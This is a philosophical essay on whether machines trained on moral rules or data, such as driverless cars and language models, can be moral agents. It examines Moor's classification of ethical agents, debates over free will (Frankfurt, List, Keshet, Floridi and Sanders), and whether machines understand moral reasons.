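# Whether machines trained on moral rules can be moral agents, and what trolley-style dilemmas show

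## Moral agency and how machines acquire moral dispositions

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to answer for what one does. Philosophers have traditionally attributed it only to humans. Over the past few decades, philosophers and computer scientists have debated whether a machine could have it too. The spread of driverless cars and of chatbots that give moral advice has made the question more practical.

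Suppose a driverless car detects a child running into the road and brakes, and on another street a human driver brakes for another child. Both children are equally safe. It seems natural to say that the driver did something good, even if it was small and she was obliged to do it, and that the car worked. The driver braked because a child would otherwise have been hurt. The debate over artificial moral agents is about whether anything like that is true of the car, or could be true of another machine.

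A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) and the survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) use nearly the same definition. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise, blame or a demand for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a woman who sees somebody drowning. We are likely to praise her if she pulls the person out, and we may blame her if she refuses to help. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself.

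Agency, moral agency, moral patiency and responsibility occur together in an ordinary adult, but they need not. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts with a purpose, but nobody sensibly blames it for theft. It would still be wrong to torture the bear for fun, so it is a moral patient but not a moral agent. On Semler's account, toddlers are in a similar position because they can act but do not yet have moral concepts. Even a moral agent is not responsible for everything its body does. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist during an epileptic seizure has not acted in the sense that would make her responsible.

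Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine, unlike any familiar creature, might be a moral agent that nobody can wrong. This could happen if some limited moral agency is possible without consciousness but being wronged requires it. They offer this as a possibility to explore and do not claim that any such machine exists. But it does mean that whether a machine can do wrong is a separate question from what we owe to it.

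### Moor's four types of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed a widely used classification of machines in 2006. He restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and again, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that gives out the right amount and a device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. There are also implicit unethical agents, such as a computer that sends spam because a virus has infected it.

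An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a range of situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor takes examples from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He also imagines a disaster-relief robot that must decide whom to help first. A *full ethical agent* can do what an explicit one does and also has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

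The important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. Moor described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which echoes Immanuel Kant's contrast between the person who acts from duty and the merchant who is honest because honesty pays. Formosa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toasters. A toaster with a warning light that comes on when the metal is hot is an implicit agent. An explicit-agent toaster would turn on the same light because it had deliberated about its obligation to warn people, though the two would look identical to an observer.

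Moor's scheme is imprecise about what makes an agent explicit. In the 2007 version, he wrote that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. The later version leaves the "as if" out of that definition. This matters because a machine that acts as if it had principles is much easier to build and recognise than one that has them. The roboticist Alan Winfield thought engineers had already built machines that barely qualify as explicit agents. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he warned against reading the four types as evenly spaced steps, because a "huge gulf" separates explicit agents from full ones.

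Only Moor's full ethical agent clearly meets the definition of a moral agent given above. Moor did not think robotics needed to aim that high and recommended explicit ethical agents as the target. He thought robots were unlikely to become full agents in the foreseeable future, if ever.

### Three ways to give a machine moral dispositions

Moor mentioned three ways a machine could acquire a reliable tendency to act morally: a large hand-written script, the training of a neural net, and evolution by a genetic algorithm. The first two are still in use, and the training of language models has added a method he did not foresee. The rest of the debate calls the result of each method a trained disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in certain ways that comes from programming or from learning on data.

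With **hand-written rules**, a programmer specifies a condition and a response. A car's rule might be to brake fully if its sensors report a pedestrian within stopping distance. *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes a more ambitious example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for an autonomous weapon. Arkin's system implements four principles from the ethics of war: attack only legitimate targets, attack them only when there is a military advantage, minimize unnecessary suffering and incidental harm, and use means in proportion to their purpose.

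The machine then stores the rules themselves, in a form that a person can read, check and edit. Much of the moral judgment, though, is made before the rules run. No sensor reports that an attack is disproportionate, so somebody has to translate the word into quantities that a program can compute. Applying rules literally also causes problems. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and Moor pointed out that a robot applying it thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or interfere with any of its owner's plans that carried some risk.

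**Learning from labelled human judgements.** Instead of writing a rule, developers collect descriptions of situations, and people label each one, for example as wrong or acceptable. An algorithm then adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network's verdicts match the labels. If training goes well, the verdicts also match people's labels for descriptions that were not in the training set. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) already listed a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions among recent projects. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, applied the method on a far larger scale.

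A network trained on people's moral judgments stores weights, a long list of numbers that together turn a description into a verdict. It doesn't store rules such as "lying is wrong", so if it labels a particular lie as wrong, an engineer cannot look up the rule behind the verdict. Correcting the verdict usually means more training. The network is trained to predict the labels people would give, which are not always the labels they ought to give, so it also learns to reproduce any prejudice the labellers share.

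A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. That text contains many kinds of moral talk, much of it contradictory. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not hold a stable one. Developers then try to narrow the range of moral views a model expresses. In "constitutional AI", a method the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, developers write principles in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and training moves the model towards the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Other methods rely more on human raters for the comparisons.

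The product is again a set of weights, this time a very large one. The written principles have influenced the probabilities that the model computes from these weights. The model does not look the principles up, as Arkin's weapon would look up its constraints, unless the developer also includes them in the text that the model receives with each request. As Keshet (2026) describes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, such a system produces text by computing a probability for every possible next token at each step, and a sampling procedure picks one. At this level of description, a disposition to refuse help with a poisoning is a low probability for the words that would begin a helpful reply.

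Unlike the labelled-judgement network, language models can also state the principle, apply it to a case that nobody labelled, and discuss exceptions. Moor thought the most convincing test of a robot's ethical competence would be to ask it to justify its decisions, since humans disagree so much about the decisions themselves. Language models now produce such justifications on request, and the dispute is now about what the justifications are worth. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, successful outputs in moral scenarios do not show that the system has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them.

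### The sceptical argument and two ways of resisting it

A sceptic can accept everything in the previous section, including that the machine behaves well, and still deny that it is a moral agent.

1. A moral agent must have free will and must understand what morality demands.
2. A machine that has only trained dispositions has neither free will nor an understanding of moral demands.
3. Therefore a machine that has only trained dispositions is not a moral agent.

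The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 is close to philosophical orthodoxy. Brey (2014) describes the traditional moral agent as a being that knows right from wrong and can choose its actions freely. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, treats the same two capacities as necessary and jointly sufficient. Himma sets a fairly demanding standard for knowing right from wrong. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", understand basic principles, recognise the facts that make a principle relevant, and be able to apply it correctly in clear cases. For Himma, freedom requires at least that the agent be the direct cause of its own behaviour, which rules out someone whom another person has drugged into an uncontrollable rage.

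A driverless car may meet that minimum, since its own control system, not a person, directly causes it to brake. Premise 2 therefore needs a richer idea of freedom than direct causation, and Keshet offers one for language models. On this view, responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, not only to the people who interpret it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Having the relevant kind of free will consists in being such an agent. Keshet argues that language models have no free will of this kind, and that the randomness in how they pick tokens does not help, because it does not make them the authors of their choices.

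Keshet's version has the advantage that it does not depend on whether the universe is deterministic. Its weak point is the evidence for premise 2. Keshet describes training as next-token prediction on human text, with sampling used only afterwards, when the model is running. That description fits the initial stage but omits the reinforcement learning described above, in which the model generates its own answers during training and feedback on those answers changes it. Many of the model's moral dispositions come from this later stage. A sceptic can reply that a score from outside is still not a reason the model recognises as its own. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the description of next-token prediction.

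One way to resist the sceptic is to reject premise 1 and lower the requirements for moral agency. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, lowered them furthest. They define an agent as anything that responds to its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. They accept that such an agent may have no free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call the result "mind-less morality". Animals and organisations can qualify as well as software. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) makes a smaller change for language models, replacing the requirement of free will with "functional autonomy", the practical ability to carry out complex moral tasks without constant oversight.

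Humans are said to need free will to overcome temptation, but Moor asked why engineers could not simply build a robot without the temptations. A chess program, after all, plays championship chess without free will. The comparison is persuasive about the quality of decisions but much less so about responsibility, since nobody resents a chess program for a bad move. Moor more or less conceded this when he said that we could repair a faulty ethical robot instead of punishing it. The general difficulty with lowering the requirements for moral agency is that if "moral agent" no longer implies responsibility, the sceptic can agree that the car is a moral agent without changing their position.

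The other way is to keep the requirements and argue that machines could meet them, which means rejecting premise 2. Semler argues that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are all possible without consciousness, which many sceptics regard as a hidden condition of both free will and understanding. Others apply an account of free will that was not written to exclude machines, such as the philosopher Christian List's three conditions. This approach is harder and supports weaker conclusions about current machines. Semler claims that a non-conscious moral agent is conceivable, not that existing systems possess even moral concepts. Formosa and colleagues also allow that future machines might qualify, but think that current ones lack genuine agency of any kind.

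The two routes are easy to confuse because people on both say that machines can be moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed the literature in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* and concluded that confusion over key concepts makes it unclear which positions are incompatible, or whether opponents are addressing the same question. If the definition includes responsibility, lowering the requirements mostly changes the subject, and the question still in dispute is whether premise 2 is true.

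Crash dilemmas, in which a car must hit one party or another, entered the debate because they seem to require a machine to make the kind of choice that would call for moral judgement in a human. Allen and colleagues opened their 2006 article with a runaway trolley and asked what a computer would do at the controls, since driverless trains were already common at airports. The same question later arose for driverless cars on public roads.

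## Whether moral agency needs free will, and whether a machine can have it

Sceptics argue that a moral agent must have free will and that a machine with only trained dispositions has none. Free will is the capacity to choose between alternatives and to control the resulting action. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity requires, and a machine's chances of having it depend heavily on which view is right.

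### The ability to do otherwise

It is natural to think that a free agent could have acted differently. The driver who braked for the child could have kept her foot on the accelerator, and this seems to be part of why she deserves some credit. According to the principle of alternate possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise.

Determinism makes it hard to see how anyone could meet this condition. It is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen spelled out the problem in his "consequence argument". If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix what each of us does today. Nobody can change the distant past or the laws. It seems to follow that nobody can do anything other than what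 they do. Incompatibilists conclude that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, while compatibilists hold that it can.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose Black wants Jones to poison a neighbour but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones were about to decide against the poisoning, Black would make him go through with it. Jones decides on the poisoning for his own reasons, so Black never does anything. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it still seems right to blame him, since he acted just as he would have without Black.

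Frankfurt built up to this case through simpler ones, including one in which somebody threatens Jones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that the threat case is not a decisive counterexample because Jones could have defied the threat, although the consequences for him would have been severe. Black's plan is supposed to remove that option.

Philosophers still dispute whether Frankfurt's case succeeds. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that it needs a mechanism that could cause Jones to perform an action he cannot avoid performing, which she argues is inconsistent with our concept of acting. If she is right, whatever Black brought about in Jones would not be something Jones did, so Jones could have avoided *doing* it. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's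 verdict on Jones and still think that determinism rules out responsibility, so the case does not prove compatibilism even if it works.

### Reasons-responsive control

If responsibility does not require alternatives, it must require some other kind of control, because we excuse people who act under hypnosis or an irresistible compulsion. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed guidance control, which an agent has if the process that actually produced her action is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

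The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a reason as a consideration for or against an action. To be responsive to reasons, an agent must be able to recognise them and to act on those she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The reasons she recognises must form an intelligible pattern and include some moral ones. To meet the standard for acting on reasons, there need only be some possible situation in which the same process would lead her to act on a good reason to do otherwise. This is why a person who knows she should stop drinking, and doesn't, can still be responsible. A true compulsion, by contrast, would produce the same behaviour whatever the reasons against it.

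To apply the test, we keep the process the same and change the reasons. Jones passes because his ordinary deliberation might have led him to stop if he had learned that the neighbour's children would drink from the same bottle. Black's plan makes no difference, because Jones acted through his own deliberation, not through Black's intervention.

A driverless car passes a small part of the test. It stops for a child but, with the same software, drives on if the child is replaced with a plastic bag, so its behaviour varies with a fact that is a reason for a human driver. However, it responds to only a narrow range of such facts. It will not speed up because its passenger is bleeding to death unless somebody has designed or trained it to. It is also unclear whether the car recognises the child as a *reason* to stop, which is partly a question about moral understanding. Finally, the process must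 be the agent's own, and critics can object that a programmed agent resembles a manipulated one.

Compatibilists disagree about what test a machine would have to pass to have free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some argue that the ability to do otherwise is compatible with determinism. Others, including Frankfurt and at one stage Daniel Dennett, deny that meaningful free will needs this ability.

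### If determinism rules out free will

Incompatibilists also divide into two camps. Libertarians (unrelated to the political kind) think humans have free will and determinism is therefore false. Robert Kane, for example, drew on quantum physics to explain how the chain of causes could have the necessary gap. Free-will sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky think nobody has free will. Besides the consequence argument, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers an origination argument, which holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her actions, but that if determinism is true, the causes of every action go back to before the agent existed.

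Libertarians about free will can easily argue that a computer running a deterministic program lacks it. But an engineer could connect the computer to a quantum source of random numbers, so that the past no longer determined what it did. Hardly anyone thinks this would give the machine free will. Libertarians will reply that the agent, not chance, has to settle what happens. That requirement is reasonable, but their case against the machine then depends on it and no longer on determinism.

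Free-will scepticism doesn't help someone who wants to separate humans from machines. If nobody has free will, a driver who brakes for a child has no more of it than a self-driving car that does the same. If moral agency also requires free will, there are no moral agents. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must deny that moral agency requires free will or mean something more modest by "free will".

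In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon makes a similar complaint about the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman. They argue that it makes no sense to tell a being how it ought to behave unless it can freely choose how to act, and they reserve this kind of autonomy for humans. Tollon objects that we would then have to settle whether humans have free will before we could say anything about machines. Johnson and Noorman do have a good example, since a traffic light and a traffic officer can perform the same function without being morally alike. But the example does not show that free will explains the difference, because the officer can also see an ambulance coming, understand why it matters and wave it through.

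### Three conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that we judge machines by the standard we already apply to people. A judge deciding whether a defendant acted freely asks, for instance, whether he was sleepwalking, not whether he could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character. List thinks this standard has three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

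1. *Intentional agency.* The system acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* There are different courses of action that it could take.
3. *Causal control.* The system's beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to how it acts.

Here, a belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a goal or a ranking of outcomes. Neither has to involve feeling, and List does not make consciousness a condition of free will.

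To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For Dennett, anything we can usefully and extensively predict in this way simply is an intentional system. List instead treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the thing is an intentional system, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. On his view, a useful intentional explanation could still be mistaken.

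Suppose a car's software tracks nearby objects, predicts how they will move and compares several possible paths, heavily penalizing any that risk a collision. A pedestrian steps out and the car stops.

The car's tracker represents a pedestrian twenty metres ahead, and that representation plays the role of a belief. The car's penalties rank outcomes, much as a desire does. "It detected a pedestrian and it avoids collisions" explains the stop well, often more usefully than a printout of the software's calculations.

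As for alternatives, the car could brake, steer round the pedestrian or carry on. List argues that intentional explanations always assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them in the light of its goals and picks one on that basis. He adds that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, such as why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction rather than stopping. This second point is weaker, because we can also ask why a coin landed heads rather than tails, and the coin had no options. The car differs from the coin because it compared the paths before it took one.

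The third condition needs more explanation. List says that a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

His example is voting in a committee. He would not raise his arm without the intention to vote "yes", and he would raise it again with the same intention in similar circumstances.

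For the car, the relevant state is its representation of a pedestrian in its path. The car would have driven on if it had lacked that representation, for example because its tracker had classified the pedestrian as a blowing bag. It would still have stopped if it had formed the same representation on a darker evening, with the pedestrian in a different coat. Both counterfactuals are true, so the representation is a difference-making cause of the stop.

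The exact pattern of electrical charges in the car's processor fails the same test. The car may well stop whenever that pattern occurs, but it would also have stopped if one pixel in the camera image had been slightly brighter, which would have changed the pattern. The pattern is too specific to be what made the difference. List says the same about humans, whose actions we explain by their intentions and not by the precise state of every neuron.

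The condition excludes some stops. If an electrical fault locks the brakes, the car's representations make no difference, and the stop resembles a human reflex. But a car that brakes for a shadow it has misclassified as a person still meets the condition, because causal control does not require an accurate representation.

One objection is that a driverless car does nothing until somebody gives it a destination. The philosopher Sven Nyholm therefore argues that we should see such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans initiate and supervise. List replies that a system could have free will while it is making choices and lack it the rest of the time, like an animal whose agency lies dormant when it hibernates. This seems right for braking, since the passenger chose the destination but did not choose to brake. The car's free will would still be very limited, and List accepts that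 free will may come in degrees.

### The objection from deterministic algorithms

A critic will say that the car never had any alternatives, because its program could produce only one result given its exact internal state and sensor data. List cannot dismiss this objection as irrelevant, because he thinks alternatives are necessary. He even resists Dennett's favourite counterexample, Martin Luther's supposed declaration that he could "do no other". In his view, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

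List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. For example, a self-driving car's computer might have only four exact states. In states 1 and 2, the car has detected a pedestrian ahead but has not settled on a response. State 1 always leads to state 3, in which the car brakes, and state 2 always leads to state 4, in which it steers round the pedestrian. Only one response is possible if we describe the car by its exact state, but both are possible if we describe it at the agent level, as having detected a pedestrian and not settled on a response. In general, an agent-level state corresponds to a set of exact states, and what is possible at the agent level is everything that some member of the set leads to. The same system can therefore be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the higher one. For List, the level that matters to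 free will is the one at which we best explain the system as an agent.

An incompatibilist will object that the car was in state 1, so it was never going to steer round anyone, and the agent-level description just leaves out the information that shows this. A tossed coin has two possible results in the same sense. List can answer that the coin is not an agent, but this does not explain why possibility at the agent level is the kind that matters for responsibility. This is the old disagreement about determinism, and considering machines does not resolve it. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists.

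He does have a strong reply to anyone who makes the objection only against machines. Human brains may also be deterministic at the level of neurons or molecules. If so, agent-level alternatives are good enough for both the driver and the car, or for neither.

### Thermostats and chess programs

A different worry is that the conditions are too easy to meet. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it to be 20 degrees and "chooses" to turn on the heating. A chess program evaluates every legal move and picks the one that scores best. It would be strange if either had free will.

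List responds by adding the restriction that we should attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. We can explain a thermostat completely as a mechanical switch, so talk of its choices adds nothing. He says the same about the chess computer, which we could describe as a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each position on the board.

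This works well for the thermostat but poorly for the chess program, because there are far too many chess positions to write the rule out as a table. In practice we would have to say that the program makes the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a footnote that this may not eliminate the language of choice. An ordinary player also has no better way to predict a strong program than to ask which move would be good for it. If it is appropriate to attribute free will wherever non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible, as List suggests for complex AI systems, then it seems appropriate to attribute it to strong chess programs.

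A standard that depends on what is feasible for us is also odd. If engineers discovered a simple mechanical explanation of everything a certain car did, the car would lose its claim to free will although nothing in it had changed. The realist version of the theory helps a little, because the discovery would show that the car had never had free will. But it leaves us unsure whether any system we do not yet understand has free will.

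The best response is probably to accept that a chess program has a very thin kind of free will. On List's view, this wouldn't make the program morally responsible, because responsibility requires both free will and moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral cognition. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack that capacity, and a chess program obviously lacks it. But his theory therefore doesn't answer the sceptic's claim that machines lack moral understanding, and he doesn't say that any existing AI system has free will.

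Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, builds on the same three conditions and argues that some agents made from language models, with added units for memory, planning and execution, already have "functional free will", meaning that we have to assume they have free will to make sense of how they behave. His two examples, described in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional military drone. Voyager is a better candidate than a thermostat because it sets its own intermediate goals and revises its plans when they fail. The drone is not evidence that any real machine meets the conditions, since Martela could stipulate its abilities. List broadly agrees with the approach but dislikes the word "functional", because it might suggest an inferior version of some other, physical kind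 of free will. He thinks there is only one kind, and that it exists at the level of agents.

### The argument from commitment

Keshet's case against free will in language models, outlined earlier, concerns systems built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of them. In full it has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Taking on commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
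3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise links responsibility to being able to answer for an action. A person who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action that she can later defend or disown, so it makes sense to demand an explanation from her.

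The second premise depends on a distinction between two ways of being about something. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and the thought means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the room's temperature only because people read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet says that the thought has intrinsic intentionality and the display has derived intentionality. He argues that a promise needs the intrinsic kind, because the person who makes it must herself understand what would count as keeping it.

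In explaining the third premise, Keshet adds that a free agent acts for reasons and has control over what it does. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's view, so a compatibilist can accept much of it.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which draws on two older arguments. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. Her answers might be perfect, but she would not understand them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get meaning if a system only connects them to other symbols, like somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Keshet thinks that a model trained only on text is in this position, and that models that also process images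 or sound are not much better off, because text still tends to dominate what they produce.

He also argues that a model does not regard its outputs as its own, since it has no unified point of view from which to endorse or disown them. He holds the same view of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several candidate answers and select the most frequent, but he denies that this amounts to weighing them as competing reasons.

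The part about random sampling is the most convincing. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a standard formula makes a token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score divided by a setting called the temperature. If there are two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88 at a temperature of 1, about 0.73 at 2, and about 0.98 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the first token every time. If random sampling were free choice, an operator could give a model more free will by turning up the temperature, which is absurd. This objection does not affect List's account, because his alternatives come from the agent-level description rather than from randomness and would be there at a temperature of zero.

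### Whether the replies beg the question

List could accept the first premise or something close to it, since he too thinks responsibility requires more than free will. He would reject the third, because he treats free will as a descriptive notion and thinks an ape can have it without taking on any moral commitments. He would also reject the second if "intrinsic" meaning requires more than states that represent the world and guide action. Dennett went further and denied that anything, even a human, has intrinsic intentionality.

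List would ask for evidence for the fourth premise. He cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Accurate internal representations could help a model predict text even though truth is not part of the training target. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of place and time that were robust to changes in the prompt. These results count against the idea that a model tracks only which words go together, but they do not show that the representations mean anything *to the model*, which is what Keshet requires.

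Keshet's replies to objections are uneven. The functionalist holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have the state. Keshet answers that functional organisation is not enough without intrinsic significance and authorship. The functionalist denies this, so he assumes what he needs to prove. A functionalist who simply asserted that the causal role is enough would also be assuming the conclusion. Keshet also claims that language models definitely lack these features, but some of his support is only that there is no evidence they have them. That would justify withholding judgement, not concluding that they lack them.

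The reply to compatibilists has a similar problem. Keshet accepts that responding to reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own could be enough for control, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a language model's behaviour. Neurons govern a human's behaviour, yet we don't usually infer that reasons play no part in it. We can't tell from a description of the low-level process whether the whole system responds to reasons. To find out, we would have to change the reasons and see what the system does.

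In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas and then introduced complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. Porter set the temperature to zero so that random sampling could not explain any change in the answers. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in their earlier answers, and concludes that they show features of compatibilist free will. But a changed answer shows only that the new information had an effect. Social pressure is usually a bad reason to change one's mind about right and wrong, so a model that changes its answer because of it may be failing to respond to reasons. A better test would vary good and bad reasons separately and check whether the model responds mainly to the good ones.

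Keshet has one reply that does not beg the question. He argues that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. This claim about behaviour, if true, would be a serious obstacle to commitment. It needs testing, though, because people also contradict themselves, and what matters is whether they can recognise and correct their contradictions.

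These points apply differently to driverless cars. The problem about symbols is less serious for a car, because cameras and radar connect its representation of a pedestrian to actual pedestrians, and the car uses that representation to brake. The problem about commitment is much more serious, because a car cannot explain, defend or disown what it did, whereas a language model can at least produce the words for doing so.

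### Moral agency without free will

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the dispute by leaving free will out of their definition of an agent. Their three criteria are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability (a system is adaptive if it can change its own rules). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of observable features we choose to describe it by.

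Their example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie designed out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each box represents a position and each bead a possible move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made, and after a win adds more of them. Somebody who watches a series of games sees a player that changes its strategy, so at this level Menace is adaptive and counts as an agent. It is not an agent at the level where the boxes and instructions are visible, because there it only follows a fixed procedure for moving beads.

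Floridi and Sanders then ask us to imagine two agents in a hospital, one human and one artificial. One kills a patient and the other cures her. A security camera shows us how they interact, make decisions and adapt, but not which is human. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents, because both can cause moral good or evil. They answer the objection that the machine is not free by saying that such systems are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. The argument about sampling counts against this answer, because randomness is not control. Their better answer, which List welcomes as common ground, is that the machine could have acted differently if it had chosen differently.

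The hospital example doesn't show very much, because the two agents look alike on a camera that doesn't record what they understood or why they acted. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between humans and computers. The dependence on levels is also awkward when applied to cars. Suppose a manufacturer trains a car's network and then fixes its weights before sale. On a single journey the car's rules never change, so it is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. Over several years of software updates it might be one. An engineer with access to the code could deny at any time that it was an agent, yet we do not think a surgeon stops being a moral agent when a neuroscientist looks at her brain.

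The more common objection is that Floridi and Sanders have changed the subject. They agree that praising or blaming software would be ridiculous. They call it accountable, by which they mean only that it is the source of something good or evil. They reply that moral evaluation involves more than assigning responsibility. Parents correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do, and we can identify a search-and-rescue dog as the source of a good action even though the dog thinks it is playing a game.

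These examples show that we can evaluate behaviour without blaming anyone, and it is useful to identify which machine caused a harm so somebody can repair it or switch it off. But the dog does not rescue people for moral reasons, which was part of what the sceptic meant by moral agency. Brey suggests calling technological artefacts "moral factors" instead, meaning parts of a larger arrangement that affect its moral outcomes. A driverless car fits that description.

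## Whether moral agency needs an understanding of moral demands

The other half of the sceptical argument is that a machine with only trained dispositions does not understand what morality demands. A network trained on people's moral judgements may label lies as wrong about as reliably as an adult does. A sceptic can accept this and still object that the network does not understand why lying is wrong, or does not care. Philosophers studied both failings in humans long before such networks existed.

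### Knowing why, and acting for that reason

Suppose a boy wants to read his sister's diary, and his mother, whom he trusts, tells him that it would be wrong. He now knows that it is wrong, but he may not know why. Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills described it through six abilities, which Semler adopts. If the boy has them, he can follow his mother's explanation that the diary contains thoughts his sister chose to keep private, and he can give the explanation in his own words. He can work out that he shouldn't read a notebook if he learns only that it contains such thoughts, and he can supply the reason if he learns only that reading it is wrong. He can also make both inferences about a similar case that nobody has discussed with him, such as the messages on her phone. If he had only memorised that diaries are off limits, he would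 have no basis for judging whether he may read the messages.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects that an account like this confuses understanding with the ability to express it. We sometimes know that something is wrong but cannot say why.

Even someone who knows exactly why an act is right may do it for another reason. Kant's shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everyone else because honesty pays. The price is fair, but Kant denied that honesty of this kind has moral worth. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's more general claim that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if her reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper's price is right because he owes the customer fair treatment, but that is not why he charges it.

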